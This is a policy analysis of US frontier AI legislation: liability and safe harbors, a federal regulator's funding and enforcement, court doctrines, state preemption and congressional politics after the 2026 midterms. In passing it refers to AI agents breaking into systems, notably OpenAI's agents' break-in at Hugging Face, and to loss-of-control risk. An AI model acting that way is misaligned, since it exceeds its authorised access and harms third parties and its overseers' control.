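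A safe harbor protects a developer from liability if it meets a defined standard. Americans for Responsible Innovation's *The Stick the Carrot and the Net* (2025) describes immunity as a "carrot" that governments can offer in exchange for outside audits and disclosure. With that protection, a company could show auditors its mistakes without fearing that a victim's lawyer would use them against it.

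The protection can vary in strength. Full immunity would defeat a victim's claim even if the standard did not cover an obvious danger. A weaker version would presume that a compliant developer had been careful but let the victim prove otherwise. The weakest would let the jury consider compliance as evidence. OpenAI's June blueprint opposes "blanket safe harbors" for severe harms, but the Institute for Security and Technology points out that the blueprint does not specify which of these options should apply or what the standard of care should be.

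Full immunity would be premature while developers write their own safety frameworks and auditors have no settled tests. Under the FRONTIER Act's yearly audit, for example, a company could write a weak framework, comply with it and earn immunity. Compliance with government-set standards would be a better basis for protection.

| Option | Who could sue | For what | Main defenses |
|---|---|---|---|
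| AI LEAD Act | Individuals, classes, state and U.S. attorneys general | Defective AI products | No defect; changes by others |
| AI Agent Accountability Act | Prosecutors; victims, as under existing hacking law | Hacking by an agent | Reasonable safeguards; no reason to know it could hack |
| SAFE AI Act's rule | Not in the November announcement | Unintended actions that harm third parties | Not in the November announcement |
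| Strict liability model bill | Victims | Catastrophic harm | The model did not cause it |
| Compulsory insurance | Same people as without it | Same harms | Same defenses |
| Nuclear-style fund | Victims, up to the cap | Serious accidents | Very few |
| Safe harbor | Mainly victims of developers that missed the standard | Depends on the underlying law | Meeting the standard |

The Senate duty-of-care draft would also require reasonable precautions, though press accounts focus on government enforcement. An earlier discussion draft, the Trump America AI Act, would subject developers and deployers to liability and a duty to prevent foreseeable harm, according to Barnes & Thornburg's *Proposed Senate Bill Could Bring Sweeping Changes to AI Liability* (2026).

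### Courts as a substitute for an expert regulator

Liability does not require Congress to predict how the next model will fail. Ohm told senators that the common law is "flexible and adaptable enough" to apply old principles to new situations. A court examines an accident after it happens, and each side can demand the other's internal documents. The July FRONTIER Act would not give its new regulator the power to demand such documents. Liability also costs little to administer when nothing goes wrong, whereas a licensing agency has to examine safe models too.

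Courts adapt slowly, however. The tanker Exxon Valdez ran aground and spilled oil in 1989, but the Supreme Court did not rule on the punitive damages until 2008. An AI company may release dozens of models in that time without knowing what the law requires. Congress could shorten the wait by writing the duty into a statute, but it would then have to make some of the technical choices it had hoped to leave to judges.

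Liability comes after the harm, which matters most for catastrophic risk. The Institute for Security and Technology observes in its reading of OpenAI's blueprint that liability after a biological attack or a loss of control "does not undo the event". Damages can pay to rebuild a power station, but they cannot bring back people who died. The threat of damages can still prevent some disasters, but only to the extent that managers fear losing the company's money more than they fear a competitor releasing first.

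Liability may also discourage companies from looking for problems or writing them down. An engineer's memo about a weak test environment can protect the public if managers act on it, but after an accident it becomes evidence that they knew about the problem. The administration's SI Force told developers on October 9 to disclose incidents immediately, but a company's lawyers may advise it to admit as little as possible. Strict liability reduces this conflict because victims don't have to prove what managers knew. Congress could also keep incident reports out of damages cases, as it already does with the National Transportation Safety Board's accident reports. Victims could still use the underlying facts and documents.

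Open-weight developers have a stronger complaint, since they cannot withdraw a model or monitor its users after release. The Future of Life Institute's strict liability bill would make them responsible for five years for reasonably foreseeable catastrophic harm from the model or altered versions of it. A university or small company might stop publishing weights rather than accept a risk it could not insure. Supporters can reply that without such liability, the foreseeable costs of a release would fall on strangers rather than the developer.

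Arnold warns that the opposite approach, making a developer strictly liable when thieves steal its weights but not when it publishes them, would let the developer avoid liability by giving the weights away. Arnold suggests either letting developers apply for a safe harbor or limiting strict liability to the largest ones. The second option would spare most universities and startups, but a victim of a small developer's model would still have to prove carelessness and might find nobody able to pay.

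## Whether a federal agency could enforce the rules

A regulator can fine a developer for a missing audit before a model harms anyone, whereas victims can sue only after they have been harmed. To impose that fine, the regulator needs staff, published rules, evidence of a violation and a court that will uphold the penalty.

### From signature to first fine

Suppose the president signs the July FRONTIER Act on July 1, 2027. Two parts of the U.S. House of Representatives text have no start date and don't depend on new rules, so they would apply at once. One is the duty to publish a transparency report with each release, and the other is the Commerce Secretary's power to issue emergency orders. Most of the rest would follow this calendar:

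| Date | Step |
|---|---|
| December 28, 2027 | Rules on frameworks, IVO licenses and model changes are due, and the channel for incident reports opens |
| July 1, 2028 | Large developers must register, publish a framework and hire a compliance auditor |
| Late March 2029 | Very large developers must have an IVO, if the first one got its license three months after the rules |
| Late September 2029 | The first IVO report is due |

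If a developer had published no framework by July 2028, the Attorney General might sue that autumn. A contested civil case often takes two or three years to reach trial, so a judge might impose the first fine in late 2030 or 2031. The company would probably comply or settle sooner.

Most powers under the SAFE AI Act would begin 18 months after enactment. On the same assumption, that would be January 1, 2029, less than three weeks before the next president takes office. The officials who set up the regulator would have almost no time to run it, and their successors might not want it.

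Developers release models much faster than an agency could write and enforce rules. Anthropic announced Mythos in April 2026, was selling Fable 5 by June and published the system card for Mythos 5.2 in November, a pace of about one major model every three and a half months. If it resumed that pace after its current pause, it would release about two models during a 180-day rulemaking, five during SAFE's 18 months and a dozen before the first fine under FRONTIER.

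Even 180 days is optimistic. The office would have to draft each rule, publish it, take comments, answer the important ones and publish a final version. Drafting, comments and revision at 60 days each would fill the whole period, leaving no time for the White House review of significant rules, which can take 90 days for the draft and another 90 for the final text. In 2009 the Government Accountability Office found that the 16 federal rules it studied had taken about four years on average.

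If the rules were late, developers would still have to produce a framework after a year, but it would not have to meet any federal minimum. A court can order an agency to finish an overdue rule, but suing for that order also takes time. Congress could instead let the office issue temporary rules first and take comments afterward.

### What CAISI has to work with

The new regulator would probably draw many of its first staff from CAISI, which the administration recently renamed the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI). The center cannot compel a company to do anything. It tests models under voluntary agreements, the first of which OpenAI and Anthropic signed in August 2024, and a company that declines to hand over a model breaks no law.

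Congress gave the center up to $10 million for fiscal 2026, according to Roll Call's *Federal AI security center measure advanced by House Science* (2026). If each employee cost $250,000 a year (an invented figure), $10 million would pay for 40 people and leave nothing for computing. *Staff at the US center for AI safety* (2026), an Associated Press report published by ABC News, calls the center "tiny" and says it has stopped publishing its research. In August, members of Congress began asking why it had stopped.

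The center also lacks a permanent head. In April the administration hired a director and fired him within days. His replacement, Chris Fall, resigned in July after three months (Bennet, 2026, *Chris Fall Steps Down as CAISI Director*). Arvind Raman, who runs the center's parent body, the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), has been acting director since.

In June the House Science Committee voted unanimously for a bill that would write CAISI into law and authorize $20 million a year through 2032. Representative Obernolte, the bill's sponsor, called the sum "insufficient". He offered amendments to raise it to $100 million, the figure in the Great American AI Act draft, and to lift a cap on how many "critical technical experts" the center could hire. Roll Call reports that he withdrew both, conceding that nobody could yet say how much money or how many experts the center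 needed.

The July FRONTIER Act doesn't authorize any sum. Its Under Secretary could charge large developers a fee, but only to cover the cost of the register. The office would have to write rules, license IVOs and read incident reports with whatever money a separate spending law provided.

| Body | Yearly budget | What it can do |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI now | Up to $10 million | Test models by agreement |
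| CAISI under the June draft | $100 million authorized | Write rules and oversee IVOs |
| UK AI Security Institute | About $80 million | Test models by agreement |
| PCAOB, the audit regulator | $362 million (2026) | Inspect, fine and bar audit firms |
| Nuclear Regulatory Commission | About $940 million (2024) | License, inspect, fine and shut down plants |

The British figure comes from the Associated Press's estimate that CAISI has about one-eighth of its British counterpart's budget. Winter and Bullock give a slightly larger gap. Britain has used the extra money to build a larger testing team, but it still cannot make companies cooperate.

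The Nuclear Regulatory Commission had roughly 2,800 staff in 2024 and oversaw 94 power reactors. It spent about $10 million per reactor, including spending on its other work. CAISI's current budget comes to $2 million for each of the five frontier developers, and the June figure of $100 million would come to $20 million each. The comparison is crude, but it suggests the June figure was reasonable and the current budget is much too low for a regulator.

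The Nuclear Regulatory Commission recovers most of its budget from the companies it regulates. Congress could fund an AI regulator the same way, which would make it less dependent on each year's budget negotiations. A $20 million fee would be about 0.6% of yearly AI spending for a company that only just qualified as a very large developer.

### Where to put the regulator

NIST is a measurement laboratory and does not regulate anyone. Bullock notes that the June draft would have moved CAISI out of NIST and made it something close to a regulator. Companies may then disclose their mistakes less freely than they would to a laboratory that cannot punish them. Congress could reduce this risk by leaving voluntary research at NIST and putting enforcement in a separate office.

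All three serious bills would put the new regulator elsewhere in the Commerce Department. Commerce has experience with export controls and complicated rules, but it also exists to promote American business. The Atomic Energy Commission likewise both promoted and regulated nuclear reactors, until Congress concluded that the jobs conflicted and split the agency in 1974.

A security agency would have staff with security clearances, secure computers and intelligence about foreign threats. After the Hugging Face break-in, lawmakers from both parties introduced a bill that would let the Department of Homeland Security shut down AI systems it considers capable of "catastrophic harm", according to Law360's *Proposed AI Bill Lets DHS Hit 'Kill Switch' On Risky Systems*. "Capable of" could be a much lower bar than the FRONTIER Act's standard of imminent risk, since a model can have a dangerous ability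 that its safeguards reliably block. Security agencies also tend to keep their reasoning secret, which would make it harder for outsiders to tell whether an order was justified or why the agency never issued one.

Authority is already moving toward the White House and the intelligence agencies. The Director of National Intelligence heads the new Super Intelligence Force, whose members include Vice President JD Vance and Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent (Carter, 2026, *Trump announces 'Super Intelligence Force' led by DNI Jay Clayton*). In the spring, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick invited two White House officials, science adviser Michael Kratsios and cyber director Sean Cairncross, to help manage CAISI. By October, the administration planned to move three of the center's senior officials to the White House to work under Kratsios and Cairncross, according to a report by The Information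 cited in Reuters' *US AI testing agency officials to move to White House* (2026).

Critics told the Associated Press that the White House might alter or mute the center's findings to please the industry. Others thought that working closer to the president could raise the center's profile and perhaps bring it more money. Both could happen, but more money would not help much if the center could not publish unwelcome results.

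### If the leadership does not want to enforce

Congress can order an agency to write a rule by a certain date, but has much more trouble making the agency enforce it. In *Heckler v. Chaney* (1985), the Supreme Court held that courts should generally not review an agency's decision not to act against a violation. If the Commerce Secretary ignored an IVO's warning about a model, an outsider who sued to force action would probably lose.

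Under the July FRONTIER Act, the Secretary appoints the Under Secretary without a Senate vote and can overrule the Under Secretary's advice on emergency orders. A hostile Secretary could therefore choose someone with no interest in the job. Congress could require Senate confirmation and make the Secretary answer each IVO referral in writing within a few days. A fixed term would help less, because since 2020 the Supreme Court has narrowed Congress's power to protect officials from being fired by the president.

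Regulatory capture is a less visible danger than hostility. An official who works closely with five companies may come to see problems as they do, or hope to work for one of them later. The bill requires IVOs to prove their independence from the AI industry but sets no similar test for the Under Secretary's staff, who would be subject only to ordinary federal ethics law.

State attorneys general are the bill's main protection against federal inaction. Those who opt in to receive reports may sue for the same fines if the U.S. Attorney General has not sued first. But a later federal case over the same violations pauses the state's case, which resumes only if a court dismisses the federal one without a binding decision on the merits. An administration that wanted to protect a developer could file its own suit and settle for a small sum, and the settlement might end the state's case. Congress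 could prevent this by letting the state object to the settlement before a judge. States have no role in emergency orders, which only the Secretary can issue and only the U.S. Attorney General can enforce.

Bullock thinks a statute would be worth having even if the Commerce Department were reluctant to enforce it, because the legal powers would already exist if new evidence changed the politics.

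### What the fines amount to

The July bill's usual maximum penalty is $1 million per violation per day, or $365 million for a violation that lasts a year. The maximum for defying an emergency order is $10 million a day, or $3.65 billion a year. The penalty for failing to register is only $10,000 a day, or $3.65 million a year.

The table compares the two larger fines with yearly revenue. In the first two rows, yearly revenue is a third of the revenue that the bill requires over 36 months.

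| Company | Yearly revenue | $365 million is | $3.65 billion is |
|---|---|---|---|
| Smallest "large" developer | $17 million | 22 times revenue | 219 times revenue |
| Smallest "very large" developer | $1.7 billion | 22% | 2.2 times revenue |
| OpenAI in 2025 | About $13 billion | 2.8% | 28% |
| Google's parent, Alphabet, in 2025 | About $400 billion | 0.09% | 0.9% |

The same fine could ruin a young laboratory but have little effect on Google. A year of maximum fines would total $365 million, which Google's parent company, Alphabet, takes in about every eight hours. Alphabet spent about $91 billion on data centers and other equipment in 2025, or about $365 million every day and a half. A fine capped at a percentage of revenue would treat companies more evenly.

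OpenAI's 2025 revenue averaged about $36 million a day. If breaking a rule raised that revenue by more than about 3%, for example by getting a product out before a rival's, OpenAI would gain more than it lost to a fine of $1 million a day. If it expected a 50% chance of having to pay, an extra 1.4% would be enough. Each violation carries its own fine, so several at once would cost more, but these fines are maximums and judges often impose less.

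Court orders matter more than fines for the richest companies. The Attorney General can ask a judge to order a developer to publish its framework or admit its IVO, and managers who disobey the judge risk contempt. For emergency orders, the bill says the judge must order compliance once the government proves a violation. A company might pay $10 million a day to keep selling a model, but its executives are unlikely to risk ten years in prison.

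The Under Secretary can't impose any of these fines, so the government has to win them in court. This is slow, but it protects the fines from one legal challenge. In *SEC v. Jarkesy* (2024), the Supreme Court held that a person accused of securities fraud has a right to a jury when the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) seeks a fine, so the agency cannot impose one through its own judges. If Congress let the new office fine companies directly to save time, developers would cite that case to contest the fines.

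### Where the courts could intervene

For 40 years, courts accepted an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. The Supreme Court ended that practice in *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo* (2024), and judges now decide for themselves what the words mean. The FRONTIER Act does not define "loss of control". If OpenAI disputed that the term covered its agents' break-in, the regulator's reading would count only as far as it persuaded the judge.

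*Loper Bright* (2024) still lets Congress expressly give an agency the job of filling in details. The July bill does this for the minimum contents of frameworks and for what counts as a substantial change to a model, and one more sentence could do the same for "loss of control". *Loper Bright* also doesn't stop judges from deferring to an agency on technical findings, such as whether a test shows that a model can break into a power grid. The sponsors should also fix the bill's cross-references, which cite lettered subsections of a definitions section that uses numbers. A developer's lawyers would certainly raise the mistake, though judges would probably read the references as intended.

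Congress must grant large powers in especially clear language. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court refused to let the Environmental Protection Agency use a general clause of the Clean Air Act to move the power industry away from coal. Under the July bill, the Under Secretary may write "any other rules reasonably necessary" to run the IVO system. If the office used that phrase to make developers carry out every correction an IVO recommended, a court might well strike the rule down. Trahan's November revision reduces this risk by explicitly empowering officials to order corrections. The emergency-order section is already clear because it names development, release and internal use as activities the Secretary may suspend. SAFE's limits on how fast capabilities may grow would need equally clear language.

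Developers could also object that a duty to publish forces them to speak. Since *Zauderer* (1985), the government has had some latitude to require businesses to disclose plain facts about their own products, but opinions get more protection. In 2024 a federal appeals court blocked parts of a California law that required social media companies to report how they defined and handled hate speech and misinformation, because the companies would have had to take positions on contested subjects.

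Most of the FRONTIER Act's transparency report looks safe from legal challenge because it consists of facts, such as a model's release date and test results. The duty to publish a justification for every significant change to a safety framework is easier to challenge. Congress could lower the risk by having developers publish the change itself and send the justification to the Under Secretary in confidence, though the public would learn less. SB 53 and New York's law raise the same question, so a court ruling on either would be a useful guide.

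The last limit is due process, the right to a fair procedure before the government takes something valuable. Under *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), courts weigh what a person stands to lose, the chance of a mistake, the value of extra safeguards and the burden on the government. In the June export-control action against Anthropic, the chance of a mistake and the value of extra safeguards both weighed against the government. The notice and hearing rules in the July bill would make its emergency orders easier to defend.

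The fines could be open to constitutional challenge. A developer that ignored a provisional order for its full 45 days would risk $450 million, and the court collecting the fine could not consider whether the order had been lawful. The Supreme Court held in *Ex parte Young* (1908) that penalties can be unconstitutional if they are so severe that they deter companies from challenging a law. Letting a judge review a provisional order within days would remove most of that problem.

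## Whether Congress can pass a law, and the place of state laws

Sponsors could fix most of those legal weaknesses with a few extra sentences, but they would still need the votes. Congress can agree about AI when enough voters complain. *House Votes 417-3 To Make AI Data Centers Cover Their Own Energy* (Scott, 2026) reports a September vote on who pays for the power equipment that data centers need. No such majority has formed behind rules for frontier developers, and none of the three leading frontier bills had come to a floor vote by early December.

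### What a bill has to survive

A committee takes up a new bill first, and its chair largely decides whether the committee votes on it. In the House, the majority party's leaders then control the floor schedule. Members can force a floor vote with a discharge petition, but that takes 218 signatures, so some members of the majority usually have to defy their leaders. In the Senate, opponents can keep debate going until 60 of the 100 senators vote to end it. Both chambers must pass the same text.

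The president has ten days, not counting Sundays, to sign or veto the bill, and two-thirds of those voting in each chamber can override a veto. If Congress adjourns during the ten days, as could happen with a bill passed in late December, the president can block the bill by not signing it.

Budget reconciliation, a procedure for tax and spending bills, needs only a simple majority in the Senate. But under the Byrd rule, senators can object to provisions that have little to do with the budget, and a requirement that developers publish a safety framework would almost certainly be one.

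### Where AI bills have stopped

Members had introduced dozens of AI bills by mid-September, according to Bullis (2026), in *Congress wrestles with AI development. Here are five bills to watch*. Few of the bills advanced far. Boudreaux (2026), in *Congress sluggish on federal AI framework*, reported in August that no broad federal framework had left committee in either chamber. Leaders of both parties had responded coolly to the June draft and said they wanted something more robust than a piecemeal approach.

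The eleven bills that Saxena counted cleared committee over the summer and then waited for floor time, of which the House had little. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) reported that around July 1, House leaders canceled votes for the second time in two weeks because Republican rebels were blocking the annual defense bill to force action on voter ID. In mid-September, St. George (2026) predicted in *AI regulation stalls in Congress as House votes on data center costs* that no vote on AI regulation would come soon. Days later the House left early and did not plan to return until after the November election, according to *Despite calls for Congress to take action on AI* (McDaniel, 2026). Wu reported that Republicans expected to act only on must-pass bills for the rest of the year.

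A Congress in its last weeks can still pass a major law. On December 1, the House gave final approval to an overhaul of energy permits, 249 to 176, after the Senate passed it 62 to 33, according to News From The States' *US House clears bill to streamline federal environmental permitting* (2026). But Congress had argued about permitting for years, whereas the SAFE AI Act was still a discussion draft that week and Senator Schiff introduced the MONITOR Act two days after the vote.

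Under the current Republican House leaders, Congress has passed at least one law that puts guardrails on AI, although Representative Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, complained in July that he could not think of any (Ted Lieu's office, 2026). The TAKE IT DOWN Act of May 2025, which the House passed 409 to 2, makes it a crime to publish intimate images of people without their consent, including images made with AI. The bill protected sympathetic victims, imposed a short list of duties, and did not require Congress to settle who regulates AI developers.

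### Preemption as the bargaining chip

Only Congress can free AI companies from following different rules in different states. This makes possible a deal in which companies accept a federal regulator in return for a single set of rules, and safety advocates give up some state laws in return for federal ones that cover the whole country. The two sides have disagreed since 2025 about how much state law Congress should displace, for how long, and what companies should have to do in exchange.

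The first version, which the House passed in May 2025, was a ten-year moratorium on enforcing most state AI regulation, and it offered the states nothing. It was part of a large budget bill that needed only a simple majority in the Senate. Gus Rossi of the Omidyar Network, which funds public-interest technology projects, told The Markup's *Congress moves to cut off states AI regulations* (2025) that the Byrd rule, a Senate budget rule, would probably stop the moratorium. He also saw it as a sign of what House Republicans wanted later. Senate Republicans got past the rule by tying the moratorium to federal broadband money, but they could not keep their party united. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the moratorium from the bill.

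Republican leaders tried again that November to preempt state enforcement of AI laws, according to *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025). This time they wanted to add the measure to the annual defense bill, but they gave up again. *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill* reports that the Senate majority leader, John Thune, called the measure "controversial" and said both sides were "kind of dug in."

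President Trump then acted without Congress, signing an executive order on December 11, 2025 that directed the Attorney General to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. He also directed the Commerce Department to list the state laws it considered onerous, and threatened to withhold some federal broadband money from states with laws on the list. He told his advisers to draft a bill for Congress that would preempt state rules.

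An executive order cannot repeal a state law, and California's SB 53 took effect three weeks after the order. To block such a law, the task force has to persuade a judge that it conflicts with a federal statute or the Constitution, and there is no federal statute on frontier AI. The government could argue that a state may not burden trade between states, but the Supreme Court weakened that argument in *National Pork Producers v. Ross* (2023) when it upheld California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs. Nearly all the farmers affected by that ban were in other states. The threat to withhold broadband funding may influence states more than the lawsuits do, at least those that badly want the money.

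In March 2026 the White House sent Congress a framework that would displace state laws imposing "undue burdens," according to Biometric Update's *Senate Republicans press national AI framework to preempt states*. States would keep their general laws on fraud, consumers and children, their zoning power over data centers, and control of their own use of AI, but they could not regulate AI development. Axios' *White House AI rollout exposes widening rift* (2026) reports that the stated aim was to get a bill to the president within the year.

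The Obernolte-Trahan draft (U.S. House of Representatives, *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, 2026) was the first of these versions to pair preemption with real duties for frontier developers. It would have barred states for three years from enforcing laws "specifically regulating the development" of models, though Roll Call notes that states could still have enforced laws on their use and deployment. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026) concluded that the language could displace all three state frontier laws. House Democrats rejected the draft within hours, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026), and unions and consumer groups also objected. LawAI, the research institute where Charlie Bullock works, thought Congress should not pass the draft as written but would have welcomed a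 similar bill with narrower preemption and somewhat stronger federal powers.

### What the July bill would leave to the states

The July FRONTIER Act would preempt state law on fewer subjects than the June draft. The U.S. House of Representatives text would bar states from imposing "new substantive obligations" on AI developers in three areas: disclosure about catastrophic risk, outside audits and verification, and incident reports. But its preemption section has no expiry date, so these limits would be permanent.

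The word "new" could lead to a lawsuit because it can be read in two ways. The California, New York and Illinois laws might survive if it means newer than the federal act, but they would not if it means additional to the federal duties. The sponsors' summary supports the second reading because it lists all three laws as targets, but a judge would start with the text.

States would keep laws that do not single out AI developers, so California's public nuisance suit against OpenAI could probably continue. They would also keep laws protecting children and rules for businesses that use AI. On a literal reading, a state could even require developers to isolate their models securely during tests, because isolation is not disclosure, an audit or an incident report. But the state could not require an outsider to check the isolation, or require the developer to report a failure. The sponsors are very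 unlikely to have intended this result.

Representative Trahan's November revision turned the federal rules into a minimum that states may exceed. Many federal environmental laws work this way. Companies would still have to follow any stricter state rules, so the revision gives the industry almost none of the relief it wanted. That may help explain why Representative Obernolte has not joined it.

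| Version | What states could not do | For how long | Federal duties in exchange | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2025 moratorium | Enforce most AI regulation | 10 years | None | Senate removed it, 99 to 1 |
| June 2026 draft | Enforce laws specifically regulating model development | 3 years | Safety frameworks, outside verification, incident reports | Sponsors reworked it |
| July FRONTIER Act | Add disclosure, audit or incident-reporting duties | No end date | Similar duties, plus emergency orders | In committee in September |
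| November revision | Weaken the federal minimum | Not applicable | Similar duties, plus orders to correct problems | No vote by early December |

### One national rule or many

The White House, most Republican leaders and much of the industry want one national rule. The White House framework calls AI development "an inherently interstate phenomenon" with consequences for foreign policy and national security. The sponsors of the July bill said they wanted to avoid a patchwork of state rules, according to Ripon Advance.

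The patchwork argument is weaker for frontier developers than for AI companies in general. Only three states have frontier laws, the laws overlap heavily, and New York rewrote its own to follow California's more closely. Five rich companies can afford lawyers to review three statutes. A startup that sells hiring software in 50 states has a much stronger complaint, but mostly about laws on the use of AI, which the June and July bills would have left in place.

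A better argument is that one state should not decide for the whole country. A developer cannot easily train one model for California and another for Texas, so the strictest large state may in effect set the rule for everyone, including people who did not elect its legislators. States also lack the classified intelligence and weapons expertise that some of these decisions require.

Preemption has opponents in both parties. In 2025, a bipartisan group of 40 state attorneys general wrote to Congress opposing the moratorium, and 17 Republican governors also objected. Americans for Responsible Innovation backs state laws because it expects states to act much faster than Congress, according to *Republicans drop Trump-ordered block on state AI laws from defense bill*, and so far they have.

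The older case for state lawmaking, which Justice Louis Brandeis made in 1932, is that one state can try a policy while the others watch. Frontier AI already has an example in the July bill, whose deadline for incident reports follows New York and Illinois rather than California. The Illinois audit law will soon give Congress evidence about auditors whom developers choose themselves. A three-year bar would have stopped such experiments for long enough for Anthropic, at its 2026 pace, to release about ten major models.

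State laws also provide protection if a federal regulator does not enforce its own rules. Broad preemption is therefore a poor trade for safety advocates while the Commerce Department doubts the danger, even if the federal text is stronger than California's law. A bill could reduce the risk by suspending state laws only while the federal rules are in force and funded.

### After the midterms

Democrats will take control of both chambers in January 2027. WilmerHale's *The 2026 Midterms and AI* (2026), a law firm's advice to clients, counted 256 House seats for Democrats to 169 for Republicans, and 55 Senate seats to 44, with a few races undecided. The firm expects AI to top the new Congress's agenda.

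| Vote | Needed | Republicans needed if every Democrat agrees |
|---|---|---|
| Pass the House | 218 | None |
| End debate in the Senate | 60 | 5 |
| Override a veto in the House | 290 | 34, or one in five |
| Override a veto in the Senate | 67 | 12, or more than one in four |

These figures assume that every member votes and that Democrats win none of the undecided seats. Five Republican votes in the Senate seem attainable, since Josh Hawley has sponsored several AI bills and Ted Cruz has been negotiating one. Getting twelve would be much harder. Democrats could abolish the 60-vote rule with a simple majority, but that would not help them override a veto.

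The president may have two reasons to refuse a strong bill. He has praised the companies' self-policing under the Joint Commitment, and his officials already have considerable control over releases without a statute, control that the July bill would have limited. The White House has asked Congress for preemption of state laws, but a Democratic majority has little reason to grant much of it. A compromise might displace a short list of overlapping state duties and leave the rest in place. Congress would then have to decide whether to give up those state duties in exchange for the president's signature.

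Republicans also disagree among themselves. Axios reported that Hawley called the March verdict against Meta and YouTube "hugely significant" and wanted to ban AI chatbots for minors, while Representative Kat Cammack of Florida called the verdict "more of a level-setter."

Campaign money has gone to both sides. Forbes described a $150 million lobbying fight over state AI laws in late 2025. Leading the Future, a campaign group that opposes strict state rules, launched that year with more than $100 million from backers including the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman. Anthropic gave $20 million to a rival group that supports safety rules. Transformer's *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* (2026) judged that the industry's groups did poorly in November, that pro-safety groups did well, and that strong legislation had become much more likely. It also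 judged that AI decided few races outside some local contests and ballot measures. The Democratic landslide makes it hard to tell how much campaign spending mattered, because any group that backed mostly Democrats would have looked successful.

In a 2025 Gallup survey, 80% of Americans wanted rules for AI safety and data security even if the rules slowed development. But WilmerHale found that candidates were campaigning on lost jobs, utility bills and children's use of chatbots, rather than on bioweapons or loss of control. A member of Congress could therefore satisfy many voters without addressing frontier safety, much as the House did with its data center vote.

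Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of state laws to survive the election but thinks a federal standard has become possible. Investors seem to have expected some change, since technology shares lost $2.5 trillion in the days after the vote, though the fall may have had other causes.

One proposal for the new Congress is a select committee on AI. Several committees now share the subject, including Energy and Commerce, Science, and Judiciary, and a single committee could build expertise and run one investigation instead of three. But a select committee usually cannot send a bill to the floor. The House select committee on competition with China, created in 2023, has investigated companies and held hearings but has to leave legislation to other committees. Existing chairs also tend to resist losing control of a popular subject. The House tried something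 similar in 2024 with a bipartisan AI task force led by Obernolte and Lieu, which produced 89 recommendations, but no frontier safety law followed. To do better, a new committee would need the power to write bills or a deadline for other committees to take up its proposals.

### What Congress can do without a new AI law

Lieu pointed out that "Congress can take actions that are not passing laws," such as holding hearings and embarrassing companies in the press, according to HR Brew's *Comprehensive legislation governing AI technology unlikely this session, lawmaker says* (2024). These actions need neither 60 Senate votes nor the president's signature. The party that controls a chamber also controls its committees, so Democrats, who could do little more than write letters in 2026, can issue subpoenas from January.

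A House committee could subpoena documents and testimony, including the internal emails in which OpenAI's staff reportedly warned about the security of its models before the Hugging Face break-in. The regulator in the July FRONTIER Act would have no subpoena power. A committee can also call federal officials to testify, and WilmerHale expects questions about the leadership, staffing and independence of CAISI under its new name.

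A subpoena cannot make a company fix a model, delay a release or pay a fine. If a company refuses to comply, the chamber that issued the subpoena can ask the Justice Department to prosecute it for contempt, but the department may decline. The Senate can also ask a court to enforce a subpoena against a private company. It did so in 2016, after a 96 to 0 vote, against Backpage, a website that carried advertisements for sex trafficking. The company began producing the documents about a year after the original subpoena. The investigation found that Backpage had edited advertisements to hide signs of crime, and in 2018 Congress passed a law on online sex trafficking.

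Hearings can also make voluntary promises riskier to break. WilmerHale advises companies to think carefully before making voluntary commitments, and to check that these match what they tell Congress and regulators. Breaking the Joint Commitment is not a crime, but knowingly lying to a congressional investigation is, so a committee chair could ask each signatory in January what its new auditor has seen. This could backfire if companies respond by promising less.

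Spending laws mostly control what the government does. Without passing a frontier bill, Congress could multiply CAISI's budget or require the agency to publish its research, but more money would not oblige a developer to hand over a model for testing. Congress could also bar the Justice Department from spending money to sue states over their AI laws, which would stop much of the December 2025 order without repealing it. Such limits usually last a year and need the president's signature, although a president who vetoes a spending bill risks a government shutdown.

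The defense bill has no such limit. It becomes an ordinary statute, so it can impose any duty that a separate law could. Congress has passed a defense bill every year for more than six decades, and members attach unrelated measures to it. The U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), dated December 8, includes laws on water projects and forests. It also includes three sets of export controls on chips and chipmaking machines, according to AIAIAI.FYI's *House defense bill adds AI Overwatch, Chip Security and Match Acts* (2026). That article relays a Bloomberg report that Congress was on track to pass the controls within days. The controls affect who can buy the hardware for training frontier models, but not how an American developer tests its models.

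A president also finds the defense bill hard to veto. Congress overrode only one veto in Trump's first term, that of the defense bill for 2021. But party leaders normally agree on which unrelated measures go into the bill, so a determined minority can keep one out. Opponents of preemption did this in 2025, and opponents of a frontier safety law could do the same.
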